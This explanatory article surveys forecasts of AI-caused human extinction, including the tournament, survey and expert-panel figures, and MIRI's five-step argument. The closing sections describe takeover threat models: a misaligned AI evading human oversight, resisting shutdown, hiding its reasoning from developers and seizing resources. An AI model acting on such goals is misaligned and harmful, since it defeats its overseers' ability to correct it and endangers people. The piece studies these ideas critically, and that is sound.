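# The Probability That Advanced AI Causes Human Extinction: Arguments, Estimates and Forecasting Methods

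## What "extinction" means in these estimates

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone, or all but a few thousand people. Others think this is so unlikely that it is hardly worth estimating. Estimates of the probability range from far below 1% to above 95%. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about machines and people, but some of it arises because people use the same name for different questions.

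The most discussed version of the danger involves a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature on what could kill everyone, describes a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle, evades it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale with no concern for whether people survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls this system artificial general intelligence (AGI), though most writers use that term for AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research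 leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

### What kind of number this is

Every figure for extinction by AI is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how strongly one person believes that something will happen. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody has a record of past civilisations and their AIs to count. Textbooks often explain a subjective probability through a bet: someone who gives an event a 20% chance should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. A ticket on extinction would be worthless because nobody would be around to cash it, but a person can still hold the belief. The belief also has to obey the rules of probability, so nobody can consistently think AI is more likely to kill everyone than to kill most people.

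Many of the best-known estimates come from superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as accurate "over short time horizons", a limit that matters a good deal for questions that run to 2100.

Outside the tournaments, people tend to quote a figure called p(doom), where p stands for probability. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. The programmer, usually identified as Tim Tyler, was a sceptic who wanted to know why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction by AI for two decades, with popularising the term, though he dislikes it. In a thread reproduced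 in the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that he spent years telling people to stop swapping made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that they then invented p(doom) to swap instead.

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the term covers many different events with very different probabilities, so people who don't specify which one they mean talk past each other. Some people even use it for nuclear war and climate change.

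### Five outcomes that people run together

| Outcome | What has to happen | People left, starting from 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | At least 10% of people die within five years | At most about 7.4 billion of those alive at the start |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Population stays below 1 million, or world output stays below $1 trillion a year, for a million years | Fewer than 1 million on the population test; no fixed number on the output test |
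| Extinction-level event | Population falls below 5,000 | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Literal extinction | Everyone dies | None |
| Disempowerment | Humans lose control over their collective future | Any number, including all of them |

The 10% threshold for a global catastrophe is a high one, set by convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that one influential definition requires only 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Ten per cent of today's population is 820 million people, 82 times the 10 million deaths in that definition. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it meets that definition but falls short of the 10% threshold.

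"Unrecoverable collapse" comes from a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The researchers asked them about an "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse of the kind in the table, beginning before 2100. Other writers use "existential catastrophe" more broadly, for any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's prospects, including some futures where nobody dies early.

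These outcomes do not form a single scale of severity, because an extinction-level event and an existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. If 4,000 people survive a disaster and their descendants number in the millions ten thousand years later, the disaster is an extinction-level event but not, on the population test, an existential catastrophe in the sense that Rosenberg and colleagues used. If 900,000 people survive and the population never grows past that for a million years, an existential catastrophe has happened without an extinction-level event.

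Disempowerment differs even more from extinction, because it concerns power rather than deaths. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. They point out that not every participant would regard this as bad. Humans have driven some species extinct and keep others as pets, so the comparison leaves open what would happen to humans.

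### One survivor in 1.6 million

The terms "global catastrophe" and "extinction-level event" don't show how far apart the two outcomes are. An extinction-level event leaves at most 5,000 people alive out of today's 8.2 billion, or one in every 1.64 million. If the survivors were spread in proportion to population, a city of 8.2 million would have at most five.

The population would have to halve 21 times in a row to fall below 5,000, whereas killing a tenth of humanity is much less than one halving.

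A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, over 160 times the threshold, according to a calculation published in Scientific American. Even if it infected everyone and killed 99.9999% of them, about 8,200 would survive. To cause extinction, the disease would have to be deadlier than that, or something else would have to kill the survivors.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and specialists, set the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors rather than zero. lbiii (2024) used the same number in a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. This threshold has two practical advantages. Somebody could in principle check the answer, whereas literal extinction would leave nobody to check it. And a forecaster who believes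 that AI would kill everyone it could reach can answer without working out whether it might miss a few isolated groups, such as submarine crews, staff at Antarctic research stations, peoples deep in the Amazon or the inhabitants of a remote island.

The drawback is that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary at the edge. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Had it succeeded, whether the result counted as an extinction-level event would have depended on exactly how many members it had. A few thousand survivors might also eventually rebuild the population, so such an event is not quite extinction, though nearly everyone alive today would die in either case.

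### Deadline, cause, condition and response

Two people can agree on the outcome and still mean different things by a percentage, most obviously because they have different deadlines in mind. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at 10%, L'Express reports. The podcaster Lex Fridman, according to King, apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. Many academic estimates run to 2100. Someone who thinks today's language models will never amount to AGI, but that real AGI will be very hard to align, should give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

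Some questions set no calendar year. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) ties its deadline to the arrival of the technology. Metaculus has shown 2% for both this question and lbiii's, but the match means little, because a forecaster who expects things to go wrong slowly could give 2% to one and 20% to the other. The choice of deadline matters much less if the danger comes all at once, soon after the first AGI.

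In the 2023 study, the gap between the worried group and the sceptics depended heavily on the question. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population through misaligned AI and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. On that question, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Because the researchers changed the deadline and the outcomes together, we can't tell from these figures how much each change narrowed the gap.

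Forecasters may also disagree about what counts as extinction caused by AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes to global catastrophe: people use AI to fight more destructive wars, AI advances dangerous sciences such as biology faster than anyone can govern them, or people lose control of an AGI. An AI acts against human wishes only in the third. If AI compressed fifty years of weapons research into five and two governments then destroyed the world with the results, some forecasters would blame AI and others would blame the governments. A forecasting question has to specify whether such cases count, or each forecaster will decide individually.

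A percentage may also carry a silent "if". The probability of doom given AGI, written P(doom | AGI), is a different quantity from the probability of doom. Leaving aside doom without AGI, the two are linked by a simple product:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving this century, and doom a 90% chance if it does, has a p(doom) of 9%. So does someone who gives AGI a 90% chance and doom a 10% chance if it arrives. They disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, but a list of p(doom) figures would show them as agreeing. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends quoting the two probabilities separately for this reason. Another doubts that splitting an arbitrary number in two makes it less arbitrary, and would rather hear how a particular development raises or lowers the danger. The split does at least show where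 two people disagree, which seems useful even if neither probability is well founded.

The last choice is whether the figure allows for what people will do about the danger. Another commenter on King's essay objects that people treat p(doom) like a constant of physics, when effective worldwide regulation might lower it a lot. A forecaster might mean "if we carry on as now" or "after everything I expect governments and companies to try", and these could give very different figures. Yudkowsky suggests replacing p(doom) by asking people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

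### One person's beliefs, many figures

Take an invented forecaster, Ruth, and write her beliefs down as a probability tree, in which each line is conditional on the line it hangs from:

- Someone builds superintelligence: 20% by 2050, 80% by 2100.
  - Humans lose control of it: 25%.
    - At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years: 50%.
      - Fewer than 5,000 people survive: 40%.
  - Humans keep control of it: 75%.
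    - Some of them use it to kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years: 5%.
      - Fewer than 5,000 people survive: 1%.

Ruth also thinks that half of all extinction-level events would leave no survivors. To simplify the calculation, she ignores disasters caused by weaker AI and assumes that whatever follows superintelligence happens before the deadline.

To find the chance of any outcome, multiply along each branch that leads to it and add the branches. For an extinction-level event by 2100, the branch where humans lose control gives 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04. The branch where they keep it gives 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Together that is about 4%. The same procedure gives the rest:

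| Outcome | By 2050 | By 2100 | If someone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Global catastrophe | 3.3% | 13% | 16% |
| Extinction-level event | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Literal extinction | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

Half of Ruth's disempowerment figure for 2100 comes from futures in which humans lose control but no mass death follows. Of the 13 percentage points for global catastrophe, 3 come from futures in which people keep control of AI and misuse it, so an estimate that counts only misaligned AI would exclude those 3 points.

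Her 25% for losing control allows for the precautions she expects people to take. If nobody took any, she would say 60%. Her figure for an extinction-level event by 2100 would then rise from 4% to nearly 10%, and her figure for disempowerment, given superintelligence, would be 60%. So Ruth could give her p(doom) as 0.5%, 4%, 20% or 60% without changing her mind, and a reader who saw the lowest and highest figures side by side would think they came from two people who strongly disagreed.

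## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Since 2022, researchers have asked several thousand people how likely AI is to destroy or disempower humanity. The typical answer was 0.38% in one group and 25% in another. The groups had little in common, and most of them were asked about different events. Only one organised panel has estimated the probability of an extinction-level event.

### The tournament of 2022

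The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered dozens of questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers, in four stages. In the first, each person forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters debated in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third, the organisers mixed the teams so that superforecasters and experts debated each other. In the fourth, each team could read another team's reasoning. Participants explained their forecasts and revised them along the way, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

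The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for questions that ran past 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say.

Accounts differ on how many of the 169 participants were experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so she probably swapped the two numbers. Most of the experts specialised in something other than AI. Thirty AI experts estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from AI and 29 estimated the probability of an extinction-level event, so the widely quoted expert median of 3% for extinction is based on 29 people's answers.

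| Median forecast in the XPT | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level event from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction-level event from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Global catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2100, it was about eight times as high. Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. In one calculation from the tournament's data, which combines both groups and excludes seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for extinction by AI this century is about one in a million and the 95th is 37%.

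The organisers also asked about disasters from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% for a global catastrophe and 1% for extinction, and the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely way for a tenth of humanity to die, at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. They thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, giving nuclear war 0.074% and AI about five times that.

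Dividing the median probability of extinction by the median probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. For the superforecasters, the result is about one in 54 for nuclear catastrophes and more than one in six for AI catastrophes. For the AI experts, it is one in four for AI catastrophes. These ratios are rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. For the same reason, the medians for separate causes may not add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters total 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause.

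Participants who gave extinction a low probability still took the risk seriously. At the start and again at the end, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophe. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when they divided the $50 billion at the end.

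The main weakness of these forecasts is their age. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A survey of participants after the tournament partly corrects for this by asking for the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the 20 or so AI experts. Someone who now regards AGI by 2070 as close to certain should probably start from the higher figures. However, the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without defining it or naming AI as the cause.

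No comparable panel seems to have used the 5,000 threshold since. The closest successor is the Metaculus question that has shown 2%, but anyone can open an account and forecast there.

### Who joined the tournament and who left

The experts were volunteers, and the Institute did not claim that they represented their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Having so many experts from the movement very likely raised the group's median estimate.

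According to a commenter on the Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter suspects that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more easily persuaded that AI could cause it. Nobody has tested that. A former participant reports losing interest because one early forecast took about 90 minutes, feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and the team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous users. If experts left for reasons like these, their departure would not necessarily have moved the median in either direction.

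Some of the disagreement may come from temperament. The Institute found that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which would be surprising if they disagreed only about how AI systems will behave.

The reciprocal scores are only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median estimates for extinction by AI were low, at 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. The latter is less than a twelfth of the figure for all the AI experts, but the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social circle whose members have spent a lot of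 time discussing forecasts with each other. They may therefore have already known what other superforecasters would say.

### What AI researchers say about extinction or disempowerment

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments do, but each respondent spends much less time on the question. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a small research organisation whose *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

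*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 answered between 5 and 24 October 2023. To keep the survey short, it gave many questions to only some respondents. It asked 1,321 for the chance, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. On a version limited to the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean was about 14%.

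Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but the question also covered disempowerment as bad as extinction. A researcher who expects AI to govern billions of healthy people forever, and considers that equally bad, could answer 90% while expecting no deaths. Extinction can't be more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", so the same people's median for extinction alone could have been anywhere from 0% to 5%.

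Grace and colleagues asked these researchers to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under that assumption, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the question without a deadline, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the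 researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Opinion probably became more pessimistic over the 14 months, but by less than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10% is the next popular answer above 5%, so a modest shift among respondents near the middle can double the median.

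A larger worry is that the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't. Only about 14% of those AI Impacts invited replied in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023, and that respondents from the four venues new to that round held much the same opinions as those from the two in the 2022 survey. Such checks can show whether, say, students replied more often than professors, but not whether worried students replied more often than relaxed ones, because nobody knows what those who didn't reply think. In 2024, about half of the roughly 10% who replied gave a probability of 10% or more. If everyone else would have given a lower probability, the true share would be only about 5%, which is hardly plausible but can't be ruled out from the replies alone.

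Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported on researchers who had skipped the 2023 AI Impacts survey or regretted taking part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, partly because some of them required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine that outperforms people at everything. The extinction question quoted above, from the same survey, does not require that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey included no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, ignored the email, as she does most requests from strangers for extra work. She noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and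 guessed that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

Critics also mention that AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace answers that her colleagues hold varied views and that she has written one of the best summaries of the case against extinction by AI. The funding is weak evidence of how 2,778 researchers outside the organization would answer.

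If other sceptics declined for Dietterich's reasons, the survey has too few of them, which would push the result up. AI Impacts also thinks its latest sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. This could push the result down, since some of the loudest warnings in 2026 have come from current and former employees of those companies. The net effect is unknown, but I think neither gap could turn a median of 10% into one of 0.1%.

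Researchers can also think a disaster is possible without worrying about it every day. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance in the distant future may still worry more about deepfakes this year.

### The same question put to other groups

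Other researchers have put the AI Impacts question to very different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University talk, using a slightly altered version of the question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The paper lists several possible reasons why these answers are so far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023: the audience chose to attend an event on the subject, it picked from ranges instead of writing a number, the question had an extra phrase, and AI had improved for more than two years. The first reason seems the most important, since AI Impacts' own median had risen only to 10% by the end of 2024. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 language models, but warns that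 their answers probably echo their training data, including the published polls.

People who work on the problem full time also give high figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on the largest risks to humanity, asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median for AI researchers in 2023.

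Those 59 were selected in several ways. They had decided that such risks deserved their careers, been invited by the organisers, answered the survey and agreed to publication. People who think AGI is a century away rarely go into AI safety, and would probably not become its leaders if they did. One researcher complained that the organisers had picked people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, given them essays by central members of that cluster, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster covers about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but doubted that the essays had affected the results much, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

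The answers also depended heavily on the word "disempowerment". One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another refused to count any future in which human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence, even if no humans were left. A third thought extinction "fairly hard" and expected most of the risk to come from the side effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. For these attendees at least, 25% would be a poor guess at the probability they give to extinction.

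### The death of a tenth of humanity

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel called LEAP to track opinion as AI changes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions about AI each month. The Institute selected the experts itself and plans to run the panel for three years. It also puts the questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

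Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and included the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI. The median expert forecast was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These figures lie between the experts' forecasts assuming slow AI progress and those assuming rapid progress.

The XPT used nearly the same outcome. In 2022, its AI experts gave a 12% probability by 2100, more than twice what LEAP's experts gave four years later. The difference probably reflects who was asked, since AI improved enormously in between and that is unlikely to have reassured the same people. The XPT relied on 30 AI experts from a pool with many effective altruists in it, whereas the Institute chose LEAP's members to cover several professions. LEAP's 5% is about as far, as a ratio, from the 2022 superforecasters'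 2.13% as from the 2022 experts' 12%, so much of the well-known gap between experts and superforecasters seems to have depended on which experts took part.

Near-term forecasts moved the other way when measured as risk per year. The 2022 experts' figure for 2030 was 0.35% and LEAP's was 0.3%, but the first covered just over eight years and the second about four and a half. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the newer forecast implies about one and a half times as much risk per year. Because the samples are so different, this is weak evidence that people now see the danger as closer.

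The Institute misreported one of LEAP's early results. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, but it reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake, and the Institute corrected the wording in November 2025. The mistake doesn't affect the question on deaths, for which the Institute asked about the likelihood directly.

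### What counts as a catastrophe when the threshold is lower

In the same LEAP round, the Institute also asked for the chance of a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were the most pessimistic of the three groups on this question, so they are not optimistic about all AI risks. The experts thought such an event by 2050 was about 30 times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity.

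Late in 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, on average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030. The 24 risks include discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, as well as weapons development and AI that acts against human wishes.

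MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the severity scale, classes a harm as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the abolition of human rights. When a risk involved several kinds of harm, the experts had to record the highest severity level that any of them reached. An expert who expected fraud to cost more than $100 billion but kill no one would therefore have rated the risk catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the top result as a 20% chance that AI would either acquire the means to build dangerous weapons or do enough harm to kill millions. That summary leaves out catastrophic outcomes that involve no deaths. Even a million deaths would be far fewer than the 820 million in a global catastrophe.

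The Delphi figures are still very high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap, since one disaster could count under several headings, so the true total could be far lower. For a rough comparison, LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a harmful event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event for which 50 deaths would be enough to count.

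Part of the difference arises because the figures for the 18 risks apply to a world that adds no new precautions against AI's dangers. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The choice of experts may matter too. Many of the 272 work on AI risk at large companies, universities, government departments or the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and someone who thought the risks trivial would be less likely to take such a job.

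### The results by outcome

The table gives medians, except for the Delphi study, which reported means. A dash means the researchers did not ask about that outcome, or asked in a form that doesn't fit the column.

| Group and date | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm |
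|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | – | 2.13% by 2100 | – |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | – | 12% by 2100 | – |
| AI Impacts, published researchers, October 2023 | – | 5%, no deadline | – | – |
| AI Impacts, published researchers, December 2024 | – | 10%, no deadline | – | – |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | – | – | – | At least 10% for each of 18 risks by 2030, with no new precautions |
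| Summit on Existential Security attendees, February 2026 | – | 25% by 2100 | – | – |
| LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | – | – | 5% by 2100 | – |

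## The view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

The best-known case for near-certain extinction comes from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its co-founder Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that every person on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's. *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case by MIRI, reports that the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

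Both claims are conditional, which makes them hard to compare with the tournament's figures for 2100. Someone who thinks governments have a 60% chance of halting AI development in time, and who accepts the 90% figure if they don't, should put the probability of extinction at 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a safe superintelligence is impossible, but MIRI says the research needed to build one could easily take several generations and doubts that the world has that long.

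The argument has five steps:

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it, and do not design its inner workings.
2. Training does not fix which goals result.
3. Almost no goals are best served by living humans.
4. A system far more capable than humanity would win a conflict.
5. Nobody gets to correct the first failure.

Each step has a weaker version that is easier to believe but doesn't get anyone to the conclusion.

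### Grown, with goals nobody chose

Engineers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network's output scores well. They don't write the procedures the network ends up using, and mostly can't read them. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who compares designing the algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

Few people dispute this, but not understanding how something works doesn't make it dangerous. Dog breeders produced friendly animals without knowing how neurons work, and a breeder who selects for temperament in every generation resembles an AI company more than natural selection does. The first step matters only if developers also fail to find and remove a dangerous goal in time. MIRI thinks they will fail, because bad behaviour doesn't come from a separate part of the network. The same persistence that gets a system through a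 difficult engineering project would get it past a human trying to stop it. If developers penalise suspicious-looking reasoning during training, the network may learn to reason in ways they don't recognise.

The second step rests mainly on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of an organism's genes, yet it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led our ancestors to nutritious food until people learned to make junk food. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, explains that our ancestors had to eat before they were clever, so taste buds evolved more easily than a concept of healthy eating. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects AI systems to end up caring about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". An AI that gives the approved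 answers on an ethics test has shown that it knows which answers people approve of, but not that it shares their values.

For this view to hold, an AI's goals must be so far from the intended ones that humans would not survive in the future it would choose once it had the power. Imperfect values alone aren't enough, because everyone has them and few people would kill everyone else if they could.

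*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* accepts the evolution analogy as a way to build intuition but denies that it settles anything. Its reason is that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't address the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used on AI. One obvious difference is that trainers can check the result, change what they reward and try again. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says both find the simplest thing that works and then build on it.

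The blogger Scott Alexander made a different objection in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written dialogue. He suggested that AI systems might pick up honest habits if developers correct them while they are still weak, as children do when their parents punish them for stealing. A punished child could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught", but five-year-olds are bad at judging when they'll get caught, so they learn the simpler rule and often keep it for life. Yudkowsky replied that this treats people as blank slates, which he called a Soviet idea, and leaves out their inborn instincts. If he is right, children learn the rule because of instincts that an AI may not have.

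This step looks like the weakest of the five. Humans are an example of how goals can drift away from what shaped them, but they are only one example, and many people still want children and nearly everyone wants to eat enough to stay alive.

### Why very different goals lead to the same behaviour

MIRI says an AI has a goal if it keeps pushing the world towards a particular outcome and finds another way when something blocks it. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has a goal in this sense, though it presumably feels nothing. MIRI expects companies to build more and more systems like this because long projects require them.

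The third step depends on instrumental convergence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful for nearly all of them.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed. A brick could hold the button down, but somebody might remove the brick or switch the AI off, so the AI has a reason to prevent both. A flood or an asteroid might destroy the button, so it also has a reason to build defences, which take energy and materials. However much it builds, some small chance of failure remains, which more resources would reduce. An AI with the goal of making paperclips or diamonds would also need to stay switched on and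 gather resources.

Arbital also gives a more formal version. It divides all possible strategies into a set X and everything else, and defines πₖ as the strategy that best achieves each goal Yₖ. X is a convergent strategy if πₖ falls inside X for most goals that can be described briefly. In the button example, X would be the set of strategies that include avoiding shutdown.

AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?* points out that people converge too, since they want many different things but often try to earn money first. Hardly any of them kill for it, which is why *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that convergence alone is not enough to expect ruin. The argument also requires that, for a wide variety of goals, the best available strategy kills all humans.

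MIRI gives three reasons to expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. People depend on air, sunlight, water and food, all of which an AI could put to other uses. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, and killing them would remove that threat. Finally, an AI that rapidly multiplied its factories might release so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months, even if the AI did not aim to harm anyone.

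All of this assumes an AI that always prefers a slightly better chance of success, whatever the harm to anything else. An AI that pressed the button with reasonable effort and then stopped would have no reason to build defences on a planetary scale. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise present the argument from power-seeking as dependent on certain assumptions. These include that the AI could get the power it seeks, that catastrophe would follow, and that people would build and deploy such systems anyway.

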